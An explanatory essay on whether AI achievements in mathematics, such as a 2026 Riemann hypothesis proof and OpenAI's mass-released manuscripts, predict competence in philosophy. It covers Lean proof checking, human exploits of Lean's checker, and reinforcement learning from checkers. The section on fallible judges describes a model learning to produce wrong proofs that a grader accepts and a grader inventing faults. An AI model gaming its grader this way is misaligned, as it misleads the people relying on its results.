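# Whether AI success in mathematics predicts success in philosophy

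## What the question asks

Mathematicians and philosophers both work mainly by argument and run few experiments. In 2026, though, artificial intelligence did far more for mathematics than for philosophy. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof was found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, and Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it passed every machine check. Philosophy has no comparable success on record. In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026), an optimist about the technology, knew of no well-documented case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem.

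The question is whether AI success in mathematics makes success in philosophy more likely, and if so, by how much. Some people expect the same systems to be good at both, while others fear a widening gap. The research organisation Forethought interviewed Wei Dai, a computer engineer with a long-standing interest in the nature of philosophy, partly about whether the philosophical competence of leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science.

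### What the two fields produce

Mathematicians produce theorems with proofs, along with the definitions and conjectures that make the theorems worth having. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is a short example. If you multiply together the primes in any finite list and add one, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so none of them divides it. But every whole number above one has a prime factor, so the list is missing a prime. Since this works for any finite list, no finite list contains every prime.

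Philosophers also produce arguments, along with distinctions, objections and imagined cases such as Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb. A predictor with an excellent record sets out two boxes. The open one holds $1,000. The closed one holds $1 million if the predictor foresaw that you would take it alone, and nothing if the predictor foresaw that you would take both. The problem is whether to take only the closed box or both. People who take only the closed box nearly always get $1 million, which seems a good reason to do the same. But the money is already in place, so nothing you do now can change what is in the closed box, and taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever it holds. Both verdicts are decades old, and philosophers now mostly add theories of rational choice that would explain one or the other, and further cases that those theories handle badly.

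Some philosophers reject the comparison with mathematics. A post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) argues that colleagues misunderstand their own subject when they treat philosophy as piling up important truths and ask whether anyone would care how a hard mathematical problem was solved so long as the answer was correct. That may be right, but it separates philosophy from mathematics less cleanly than it seems to. De Toffoli and Duede make much the same complaint about mathematics in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, where they argue that a proof should give people understanding as well as a correct result.

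A plainer similarity between the two fields is that their claims are largely *a priori*, meaning that people can know them by reasoning, without observation or experiment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori and A Posteriori* allows one exception, the experience of learning the language. Anyone who understands the words can know that all bachelors are unmarried, but to know that it is raining you have to look outside. Mathematical truths are the standard example of *a priori* knowledge (Moser 2011, *A priori*). Newcomb's problem is also *a priori*, since no experiment would tell you which choice is rational. Not all philosophical questions are, though. Strohmaier points out that a question in metaphysics may require you to consult physics.

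The term "a priori" describes where a justification comes from, not how secure it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge*, philosophers disagree about whether other evidence, including experience, can defeat an a priori justification. For example, someone might work through a long proof, find it convincing, and then hear that several experts have found a mistake in it. The person's reasons were a priori, but it would still be unwise to ignore the experts.

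The distinction between checkable and conceptual questions will matter more. A *checkable question* is one for which people can test a proposed answer by a procedure that nearly everyone accepts. A *conceptual question* has no accessible ground truth and no agreed method, but people can still make progress on it by arguing. The second definition comes from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), which gives ethics, free will and consciousness as prime examples. The paper counts the Riemann hypothesis and the question of whether some chemical causes cancer as non-conceptual. This distinction is separate from the one between a priori and empirical questions: the cancer question is checkable and empirical, the Riemann hypothesis is checkable and a priori, and Newcomb's problem is conceptual and a priori. A checkable question can still be hard. The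 Riemann hypothesis was checkable even when nobody had a proof to check. Many topics include both kinds of question. In voting theory, for example, people can check whether a given set of axioms is consistent, but whether those axioms capture what we mean by a fair election is a conceptual question.

Arguments about conceptual questions can still be good or bad, and Cooper and colleagues think people can often judge an argument even when they can't judge its conclusion. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, roughly the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being, and Bob objects that the theory fails when the amounts of well-being are infinite. His objection is sensible, but it would be nearly irrelevant if Alice had said at the start that she was only discussing finite cases. Utilitarians and their opponents can agree on both points without settling whether utilitarianism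 is right.

*Philosophical competence* is the ability to find, assess and improve arguments and concepts on philosophical questions, including new ones. The definition doesn't require reaching the true answer, because that would make competence impossible to recognise on disputed questions. It includes new questions because language models have read an enormous amount of philosophy and can recite the standard objections to utilitarianism mostly from memory. Philosophers haven't settled how high the standard should be. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) describes a prototype AI philosophy system called Pensatura. Clay wants a standard that would challenge the best philosophers working on a question, and asks the profession to help work out when such a system would count as a success. Other philosophers have begun testing AI systems, for instance through the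 essay competition that Weinberg (2026) describes in *A Request from an AI*.

### Philosophy needs no laboratory

The simplest argument for expecting AI to do well in philosophy is that philosophy is a priori. The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog makes this argument in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a July 2026 guest essay for Forethought. Bentham's Bulldog argues that once there are very large numbers of capable AI systems, much of what holds research back will be the need for physical work, such as growing cells or building telescopes. Philosophy mostly doesn't require such work. For example, nobody needs a physical experiment to find the right answer to Newcomb's problem. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that philosophy should progress faster than narrowly empirical fields.

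As stated, this is an argument about speed. To make it an argument about quality, you need a further premise, that a system that reasons well about one a priori subject will reason well about another. People want to add that premise because of AI's results in mathematics. Bentham's Bulldog says the a priori point "doesn't suffice" to show that AI will be good at philosophy, and identifies the main difficulty, that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable.

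Checking matters even when the reasoning is good, because nobody reasons well enough to go uncorrected for long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an argument has twenty steps and a system gets each step right with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The whole argument is then sound with probability 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 0.36. If the system makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one is sound is about 99 per cent. A reliable way to check each step would let you discard the failures and keep a sound argument, making a fairly error-prone system a dependable source of sound arguments. Without that check, three or four of the ten arguments are sound on average, but you can't tell which, and a faster system would only give you more arguments with the same problem.

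Klowden and Tao (2026) argue in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that mathematicians are unusually able to reach consensus because anyone can, in principle, check an argument by insisting that its author spell it out until each step is a plain application of accepted axioms and rules of inference. Their example is Edward Nelson's 2011 claim that the Peano axioms, the standard axioms of arithmetic, contradict one another. Hardly any mathematicians believed him, but they didn't have to settle the matter by majority opinion. Others pointed out a subtle flaw in the argument, and Nelson acknowledged it and withdrew the claim.

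The dispute over Newcomb's problem has no step at which one side has to say, as Nelson did, that its argument fails. Each side already knows the other's best argument and has allowed for it. In the discussion under *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, an online essay from April 2026, one reader was baffled by an acquaintance who granted that people who take one box end up richer but still argued for taking two. Another reader replied that this fact is close to being part of the problem's statement, so anyone surprised that people who defend taking two boxes accept it has misunderstood them.

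The survey figures look like what you'd expect from that. In the 2020 survey of philosophers by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards taking one box in Newcomb's problem and 39 per cent towards taking two, according to the breakdown in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. Among the 48 decision theorists, who study such problems, the figures were 21 and 73 per cent. Expertise might move people towards the truth, or people who find the case for two boxes attractive might be likelier to become decision theorists. We can't separate these explanations using the survey. Philosophers also disagree about whether the mind is physical, with 52 per cent for and 32 per cent against in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Bourget and Chalmers, who ran the survey, say in *Philosophers on Philosophy* that it is not clear whether philosophy tends to converge to the truth.

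### Ability, method and training

If the a priori nature of both fields doesn't justify inferring AI success in philosophy from success in mathematics, something else might. People often conflate three other possible justifications, but each can fail independently of the others.

Success in mathematics might predict success in philosophy because both draw on a general capacity for reasoning. Bentham's Bulldog supports this with an analogy from evolution. Solving Newcomb's problem never helped our ancestors reproduce, yet natural selection produced a broad faculty of reason that people have used to do philosophy. Training an AI to be very intelligent might likewise produce philosophical competence by default. The essay also raises the worry that reasoning may only make a set of beliefs more coherent, so that someone who reasons flawlessly from bad premises can end up consistent and wrong.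 Mathematicians mostly start from premises that their colleagues already accept, so a system could be superb at the reasoning without anyone having tested its judgement about which premises to start from. Bentham's Bulldog could see this going either way, which seems fair.

The claim that mathematics and philosophy share a method is a separate one, about the fields themselves and not the abilities of whoever works in them. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* summarises the view of Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, that philosophy is a science in the way that mathematics is, that no fundamental gap in method separates it from the other sciences, and that it advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers. If so, an AI that can carry out the methods of mathematics and science should be able to carry out those of philosophy, and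 many copies could work on pieces of a problem at once. The essay considers Wei Dai more likely to be right than Williamson. Dai objects that mathematics has logic and set theory as a formal account of what it is doing, and science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for prediction that gives more weight to simpler hypotheses, while philosophy has nothing remotely like either.

Dai is right that philosophy lacks a formal account, but such an account may not be what it lacks most. More than two thousand years before modern set theory, Euclid's readers could agree that a proof worked. They had rough agreement about when an argument was finished, which philosophers are also short of.

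Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman that would put a shared method to practical use. The plan is to build several very capable AI systems that reason in different ways, for example by giving different weight to intuitions or to simplicity. The system that does best on questions with verifiable answers would then be asked about philosophy. This works only if the best way to reason about checkable questions is also the best way to reason about conceptual ones, and nobody can verify that by looking at checkable questions alone.

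The remaining candidate is *transfer*, meaning improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. Developers now do much of their training on mathematics by *reinforcement learning with checkable rewards*, in which the model attempts problems and an automatic test rewards correct answers. This training might also make the model better at philosophy, even if the two subjects seem to have little in common.

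Transfer is the easiest of the three to measure, and a related case offers some evidence. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small language model on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, with an automatic check on the answers. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended conversation, rose from 4.3 to 29.9 per cent. They trained another copy on 5,000 open-ended prompts, using a second model's prediction of human preferences as the reward, and that copy reached 61.2 per cent. On a standard mathematics test the two copies scored almost the same, at 79.8 and 79.2 per cent. Mathematical training therefore carried over to conversation, but produced less than half the gain that open-ended training did, while open-ended training carried over to mathematics remarkably well. However, the test measured conversation rather than philosophy, and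 another language model did the judging. Some of the rise from 4.3 per cent may also just be a raw model learning to give orderly answers.

### The inference in numbers

Mathematical success can be evidence of philosophical competence and still be weak evidence. Its strength depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. All the numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

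Suppose an AI system has a 0.3 chance of being philosophically competent, before you know anything about its mathematics. Suppose also that a competent system would prove famous open theorems with probability 0.9 and an incompetent one with probability 0.3, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. Out of 100 such systems, 30 are competent, and 27 of those prove the theorems. Of the 70 incompetent systems, 21 also prove them. So 27 of the 48 successful systems are competent, and learning that a system has succeeded should raise your probability that it is competent from 0.3 to about 0.56.

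But suppose a system with no philosophical competence can also succeed, by generating attempts until one passes a proof checker. Such a system might succeed with probability 0.8. The 30 competent systems still give 27 successes, and the other 70 now give 56, so 27 of the 83 successes come from competent systems. Seeing a machine prove a theorem that defeated mathematicians for generations would then raise your probability that it is competent at philosophy only from 0.30 to about 0.33.

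Proving more theorems doesn't solve this problem. If a second success were independent evidence, again with a ratio of 3, the probability would rise from 0.56 to about 0.79. But successes that came about in the same way aren't independent. Once a system has proved one famous theorem by search and checking, you would expect it to prove others like it, competent or not, so the next proof adds little evidence.

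People who disagree about the inference may well agree on the 0.9. They disagree mostly about the other number, the chance that a system with no philosophical competence would have done just as well in mathematics. That chance is low if the two fields rely heavily on a shared ability, or if mathematical training transfers strongly to philosophy, since the training that produced the theorems would then have left few systems philosophically incompetent. It is high if the mathematical success came mostly from the checker. Which is closer to the truth depends on what the checker contributed to the Riemann proof, how mathematicians have come to agree on a proof or failed to, what happened when a philosophical question turned into a mathematical one, and how AI systems fare when people who know philosophy judge their arguments.

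## The Riemann hypothesis proof and the role of proof checkers

The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the prime numbers can deviate from their expected distribution. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the usual formula for estimating that count overshoots by about 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error at one million can't exceed about 550, and for larger numbers the limit grows only a little faster than the square root of the number. Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the primes, lie on a single line in the complex plane, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones. Pagel (2026) points out in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that computers had confirmed this for the first 12 trillion zeros and almost nobody thought the hypothesis false. But no computer can check infinitely many zeros, so mathematicians spent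 a century proving theorems that assumed the hypothesis was true.

In August 2026 Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, although Anthropic reported that the attempt produced a related result as a by-product. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, later spent about six weeks on the problem with Claude, from 6 October to 16 November by the timeline that Maier (2026) summarises in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. They used a model that Anthropic had not released, according to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

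Their argument is derived from Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields by constructing polynomials that vanish to high multiplicity. The polynomial (x − 2)³, for example, has a zero of multiplicity three at 2. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this multiplicity. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Alpöge had started with a simpler setting that already contained two of the ideas, then guided the work to the corresponding situation in the full problem. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that after this, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". It's hard to say how much the human partner mattered. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who writes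 the blog Persiflage (2026) thinks Alpöge is perhaps the most adept at getting new theorems out of AI, but doesn't know how much of that is due to skill and how much to better models and more computing power.

On 20 November Alpöge published a four-page note and an archive of computer code, but no paper containing the proof. The archive holds 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. A prose version that Alpöge drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages, and he chose not to publish it. He also wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Experts therefore could not check the proof in the usual way, by reading it for months.

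Two other results arrived in a similar way that autumn. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether their solutions can "blow up" into physically impossible infinities. In September OpenAI announced a proof that they can. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged the company took up the problem after learning of his work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies this. Its proof allowed an outside force to act on the fluid, and in November Buckmaster and Alpöge proved the stronger result that blow-up can happen without one. Anthropic's solution to the invariant subspace problem followed on 2 December. A rotation of ordinary space leaves its axis in place, and the problem is whether every well-behaved linear operation on a certain infinite-dimensional space likewise keeps some smaller part of the space within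 itself. The mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that Anthropic's five-page paper, signed by Claude, gives a counterexample. Researchers at the company confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed the proof checkers.

### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians' proofs usually leave out a good deal and rely on what the reader already knows. De Toffoli and Duede add that small mistakes are not infrequent. A formal proof includes every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. That takes far too many steps to do by hand, so people write the proof in a formal language and use a program called a *proof assistant* to check each step. Alpöge, Buckmaster and OpenAI used a proof assistant called Lean. Restating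 an informal claim or argument in a formal language is called *formalisation*.

A theorem in Lean has a formal statement and a proof term. For example, the claim that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true has the formal statement `P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P`. Its proof term is `fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`, which takes any proof h of "P and Q" and puts its second part before its first. A small program called the kernel computes what the term proves and checks that it matches the statement. Here it does, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the term had kept the parts in their original order, it would have proved "P and Q" instead, and the kernel would have rejected it. Larger proofs work the same way. Their terms use earlier theorems, whose proofs trace back to a few axioms.

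The kernel checks a proof term in the same way whether it came from a mathematician, a search program, or a language model that misunderstood the problem and found the proof by chance. Only the kernel has to be right, so its designers keep it small enough for people to inspect and to reimplement in another programming language.

People try to get false proofs past Lean, sometimes for fun. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, exploited a fault in a Lean function that extracts pieces of text. Given an extremely distant position, the function returned an empty string under Lean's logical definition, but the compiled code returned the whole text. This is a contradiction, and anything can be proved from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was sound, but the proof relied on an extra axiom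 that lets Lean accept the results of compiled code. Anyone who listed the theorem's axioms in Lean would have seen it.

A fault in July was worse, because it was in the kernel. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd, and Lean accepted it. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a plain falsehood, and a fix followed within an hour of the report. A separately written checker, nanoda, didn't share the fault. However, the release notes from Lean (2026) warn that a proof could exploit the kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in another checker at the same time, and Kumar had shown how to do this with nanoda.

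The people who checked the Riemann proof therefore ran many tests. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the archive and obtained the same proof. Two tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as defined in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. Rubinstein found that the Riemann proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 declarations behind it. The communities announced full confidence in the proof on 21 November, the day after Alpöge's note. Mathematicians usually need months to check a result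 of this size, as Yates (2026) observes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

Some mathematicians were still unhappy. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no human could claim to understand the document or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could be fully certain that it was correct. The objection about certainty looks weak now, because a referee reading 250,000 pages would be far more likely to miss a mistake than half a dozen independent programs would be to all miss the same one. The objection about understanding was fair, and Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in formalisation, made it too, saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". But understanding may come fairly quickly. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude, posted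 a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length, and it also passed Rubinstein's checks. Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, but it still assumes thirteen steps of the argument without proving them.

### Learning from a checker

Developers can also use the checkers that verify proofs for people to train a model. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model makes a batch of attempts at a problem, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. An automatic test marks each attempt, typically with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The developers then adjust the model to make attempts like the successful ones more probable and attempts like the failures less so. They repeat this many times with other problems.

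The adjustment step can follow a rule of this kind:

θ_new = θ + α · (1/N) · Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · ∇ log p(yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and α is the step size. N is the number of attempts, yᵢ is the i-th attempt, rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the average reward for the batch. p(yᵢ) is the probability that the current model produces that attempt, and ∇ log p(yᵢ) is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise that probability. Σ means adding up the results for all the attempts. Ronald Williams published the basic rule, called REINFORCE, in 1992, and developers now use many refinements of it.

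Suppose a model has a single adjustable number that sets how often it tries induction on a certain type of problem, currently 20 per cent of the time. It makes ten attempts. The two that use induction pass and the other eight fail. The average reward is 0.2, so each success gets a weight of 0.8 and each failure a weight of −0.2. With a step size of 1 and the standard logistic formula for turning the number into a probability, one update raises the share of attempts that use induction from 20 to about 23 per cent, without anyone telling the model that induction was the right method. If all ten attempts had failed, every reward would have equalled the average, so every weight would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing. This kind of training therefore only works on problems that the model can already solve occasionally.

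Google DeepMind's AlphaProof did this with Lean as the test. DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into tens of millions of formal statements, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove them. Bad translations did little harm because AlphaProof could still practise on them. For the hardest questions, AlphaProof generated many variants and trained on those first, which is one way to deal with batches in which no attempt succeeds. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, which was silver-medal standard and one point short of gold. People had translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days. The journal *Nature* published DeepMind's paper in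 November 2025, according to Lean's timeline.

An exact checker matters most when success is rare. Suppose a system makes 10,000 attempts at a proof and one in 1,000 is right. An exact checker would find the 10 or so right attempts. A judge who passes every right attempt but also 5 per cent of the wrong ones would accept those 10 along with about 500 wrong ones, so only about 2 per cent of the accepted attempts would be right. If the system were trained on the judge's verdicts, about 98 per cent of the rewards would go to wrong proofs, and the system would get better at writing wrong proofs that the judge accepts.

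A second judge with the same error rate would cut the wrong attempts from 500 to 25 if the two judges' mistakes were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a wrong proof that fools one careful reader tends to fool another.

The same judge works well when the system is already strong. If half of the 10,000 attempts are right, the judge accepts 5,000 right ones and 250 wrong ones, so 95 per cent of what it accepts is right. Whether you can do without an exact checker therefore depends a lot on how good the system already is.

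### Gold medals in ordinary language

The 2025 olympiad shows that AI's skill at proofs did not come only from having Lean to check them. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a proof assistant. The olympiad's coordinators marked DeepMind's proofs, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. The company Harmonic reached the same score with formal proofs in Lean, so both approaches worked.

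It is harder to establish how such proofs were graded during training, because OpenAI and DeepMind described their methods only in general terms and neither said what assigned the rewards. Alexander Wei of OpenAI said at the time that multi-page proofs are hard to verify and that progress had meant going beyond clear-cut, checkable rewards. DeepMind mentioned new reinforcement learning techniques and a collection of high-quality solutions.

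The Chinese developer DeepSeek did explain its training method in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a November 2025 paper about a model that also solved five of the six problems. Human experts first scored a set of written proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. DeepSeek trained a language model to predict those scores and list the faults it found. That model could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults, so DeepSeek trained another to check whether the listed faults were real. The resulting grader then supplied the rewards for training the model that wrote the proofs. As the proofs improved, DeepSeek updated the grader by running it many times on new proofs and training it on the combined verdicts.

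So a model can learn to write proofs from a fallible judge. This is probably the best evidence here that mathematical success will carry over to philosophy, which also has fallible judges. But DeepSeek's grader was only as good as the expert scores it learned from, and those were useful because mathematicians mostly agree on whether a proof has a fatal flaw. If half the experts had given a proof 1 and the other half 0, the grader would have had nothing consistent to learn.

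The autumn's research results relied on proof checkers to varying degrees. Confidence in the Riemann proof rests almost entirely on Lean, since no human has read all of it. OpenAI also put its Navier–Stokes result fully into Lean, and Buckmaster said that he and Alpöge had Lean-verified proofs too (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). But certifying a proof isn't the same as finding it. Claude volunteered to write a paper on the by-product of its failed attempt in August, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined the work while Claude and another employee formalised it. Formalising an existing argument has also become much easier. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, only about 45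 per cent came with any Lean code.

A checker can also help a great deal with the search. Suppose a proof needs 100 lemmas and a system has a 0.1 probability of proving each one on each attempt. The chance of getting all 100 right in a single unchecked run is 1 in 10^100. If a checker tests each lemma, the system can retry each one until it passes, and it needs about 1,000 attempts in all. A system that depended on this could therefore excel in mathematics but fail badly in fields without such a checker.

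But this saving comes only after someone has chosen the lemmas, because Lean can reject a bad proof of a lemma but can't suggest a chain of theta lifts. Pagel argues that you can't brute-force problems like these, and that the AI systems work more like a research team, proposing a strategy, splitting it into smaller claims and abandoning dead ends. That seems right, and it counts against the idea that a system with no wider reasoning ability could have found the Riemann proof by generating text until Lean's kernel accepted something.

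It doesn't count against a subtler version, in which years of checkable rewards taught the model very good judgement specifically about mathematical strategy. Nobody outside Anthropic can assess that, because neither the model nor the details of its training are public. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the methods to generalise to "anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky meant this as a warning, because that category is broad and includes AI research, but it doesn't obviously include Newcomb's problem.

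### What the kernel cannot certify

The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but it cannot check whether the statement expresses what its author meant. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, gives a small example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A formalisation that lets a, b and c be any natural numbers looks correct but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will still accept it as a well-formed statement.

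That slip would come to light when nobody could prove the claim. A formal statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If the formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem covered only exponents divisible by 4, it would be true, and Fermat knew how to prove it. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, and a careless reader might think it had verified the whole theorem.

OpenAI's October release contains mismatches of this second sort. Xena counts 290 results in it that came with Lean code, and in around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of the papers sets out to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive but lesser result. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but anyone who had heard only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily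 have believed that a computer had checked the proof of the conjecture.

For some theorems, just understanding what the formal statement says takes a lot of work. A draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of those carefully, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom had proved it. This is some evidence, because the theorem is an exact list, and a mistake in one entry would very likely make it false and so unprovable. But it can't exclude every mistake that makes a statement easier to prove.

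The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its formal statement was already in Mathlib before Alpöge's proof existed, and experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted it. Maier reports a further test, which used the long-known equivalence between the hypothesis and Robin's inequality, a statement about the sum of a number's divisors. Volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an earlier formalisation of that equivalence and got a formal proof of Robin's inequality, as they should have if the formal statement expressed the hypothesis correctly.

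Lean could not settle Newcomb's problem the way it could confirm a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. You can prove that people who take one box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000. You can also prove that taking both adds $1,000 to whatever the closed box holds. Lean would accept both theorems, as philosophers on both sides already do. They disagree about which calculation determines what it is rational to do. Adding a definition of "rational" to Lean wouldn't settle this, because the definition is what they disagree about.

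## OpenAI's 337 results and the parts of mathematics that cannot be checked

On 6 October 2026, about six weeks before the Riemann proof appeared, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, written by an internal model that the public could not use. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. One manuscript proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which is that all nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. Another proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately.

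OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). These were known open problems, so the model didn't have to work out which questions were worth asking. Weinberg (2026), in *Those OpenAI Math Results*, counts 337 results, while Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems. The gap may come from how strictly people count. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 and special cases of another 27 per cent, or about 335 in total. On either count, the model made progress on fewer than one in ten of the problems it was given.

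OpenAI had Lean proofs for about 42 per cent of the results, although the formal statement sometimes covered less than the paper's main theorem. Mathematicians had to check the rest by reading the manuscripts. OpenAI warned in notes quoted by the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) that some unformalised results "could have issues". By 8 October it had revised more than a dozen manuscripts and removed three over a sign error, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Leech and colleagues consider this number of repairs normal for research at this level.

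Few mathematicians doubted that the results were important. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers, said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) that one of the proofs would have won a human "an instant Fields Medal". Häggström (2026) wrote in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* that the results included solutions to several problems he had worked on for years and failed to solve. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the day the results came out one of the biggest in mathematical history, but he also thought, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), that no human yet understood more than a few of the proofs, if any.

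Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture. She found the manuscript "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". It cited irrelevant papers and relied on earlier work with no explanation of how that work got around known impossibility results. To find out what one central component achieved, she asked Astra, an OpenAI model, which pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper. She still thought people had a lot to learn from the proof.

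OpenAI didn't present the manuscripts as finished mathematics either. *AI-assisted science* (Reece, 2026) quotes a later release in which the company described such papers as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

### Five kinds of mathematical work

In the release, people had made the conjectures and chosen the problems, the model supplied the proofs, and people then had to explain them to one another. Mathematicians also define the objects they study. Of these five parts of mathematical work, only proving has a complete automatic test.

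Conjectures can be partly checked. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime when n is 0, 1, 2 and 3, so you might conjecture that it is always prime. A computer will confirm this up to n = 39 and refute it at n = 40, where the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. So a program can rule out many false conjectures, and a prover may settle some of the others. But neither can check whether a conjecture is worth having. "Every whole number ending in 7 is odd" is true but trivial, and a computer could quickly print a million statements like it.

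Definitions are similar. Lean can check that a definition is well formed and can check a proof that something satisfies it, but a definition can pass both tests and still be useless. For example, you could define a new type of number as a prime whose digits add up to a multiple of 11, and Lean would accept the definition.

There is no automatic way to test in advance whether a problem is worth working on. You can count the results it led to afterwards, but that may take decades, and you never find out what the same people would have done with a different problem.

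The best way to test an explanation is to try it on readers. You could give one group of students the explanation and another group only the proof, then see which group solves related problems better. A developer could automate a version of this with a weaker AI model as the student, although what helps a model may not help a person. Good exposition is also poor evidence of good mathematics. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told the research group Epoch AI that he had counted 12 or 13 papers on the Hodge conjecture posted over two months, and that all but one were nonsense. Their writing style convinced him that language models had produced them. The worst one had a reasonable and interesting introduction, and he didn't find the nonsense until the middle of the paper. The Unique Games manuscript has the opposite problem, because Lean accepts its proof but an expert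 can hardly read it.

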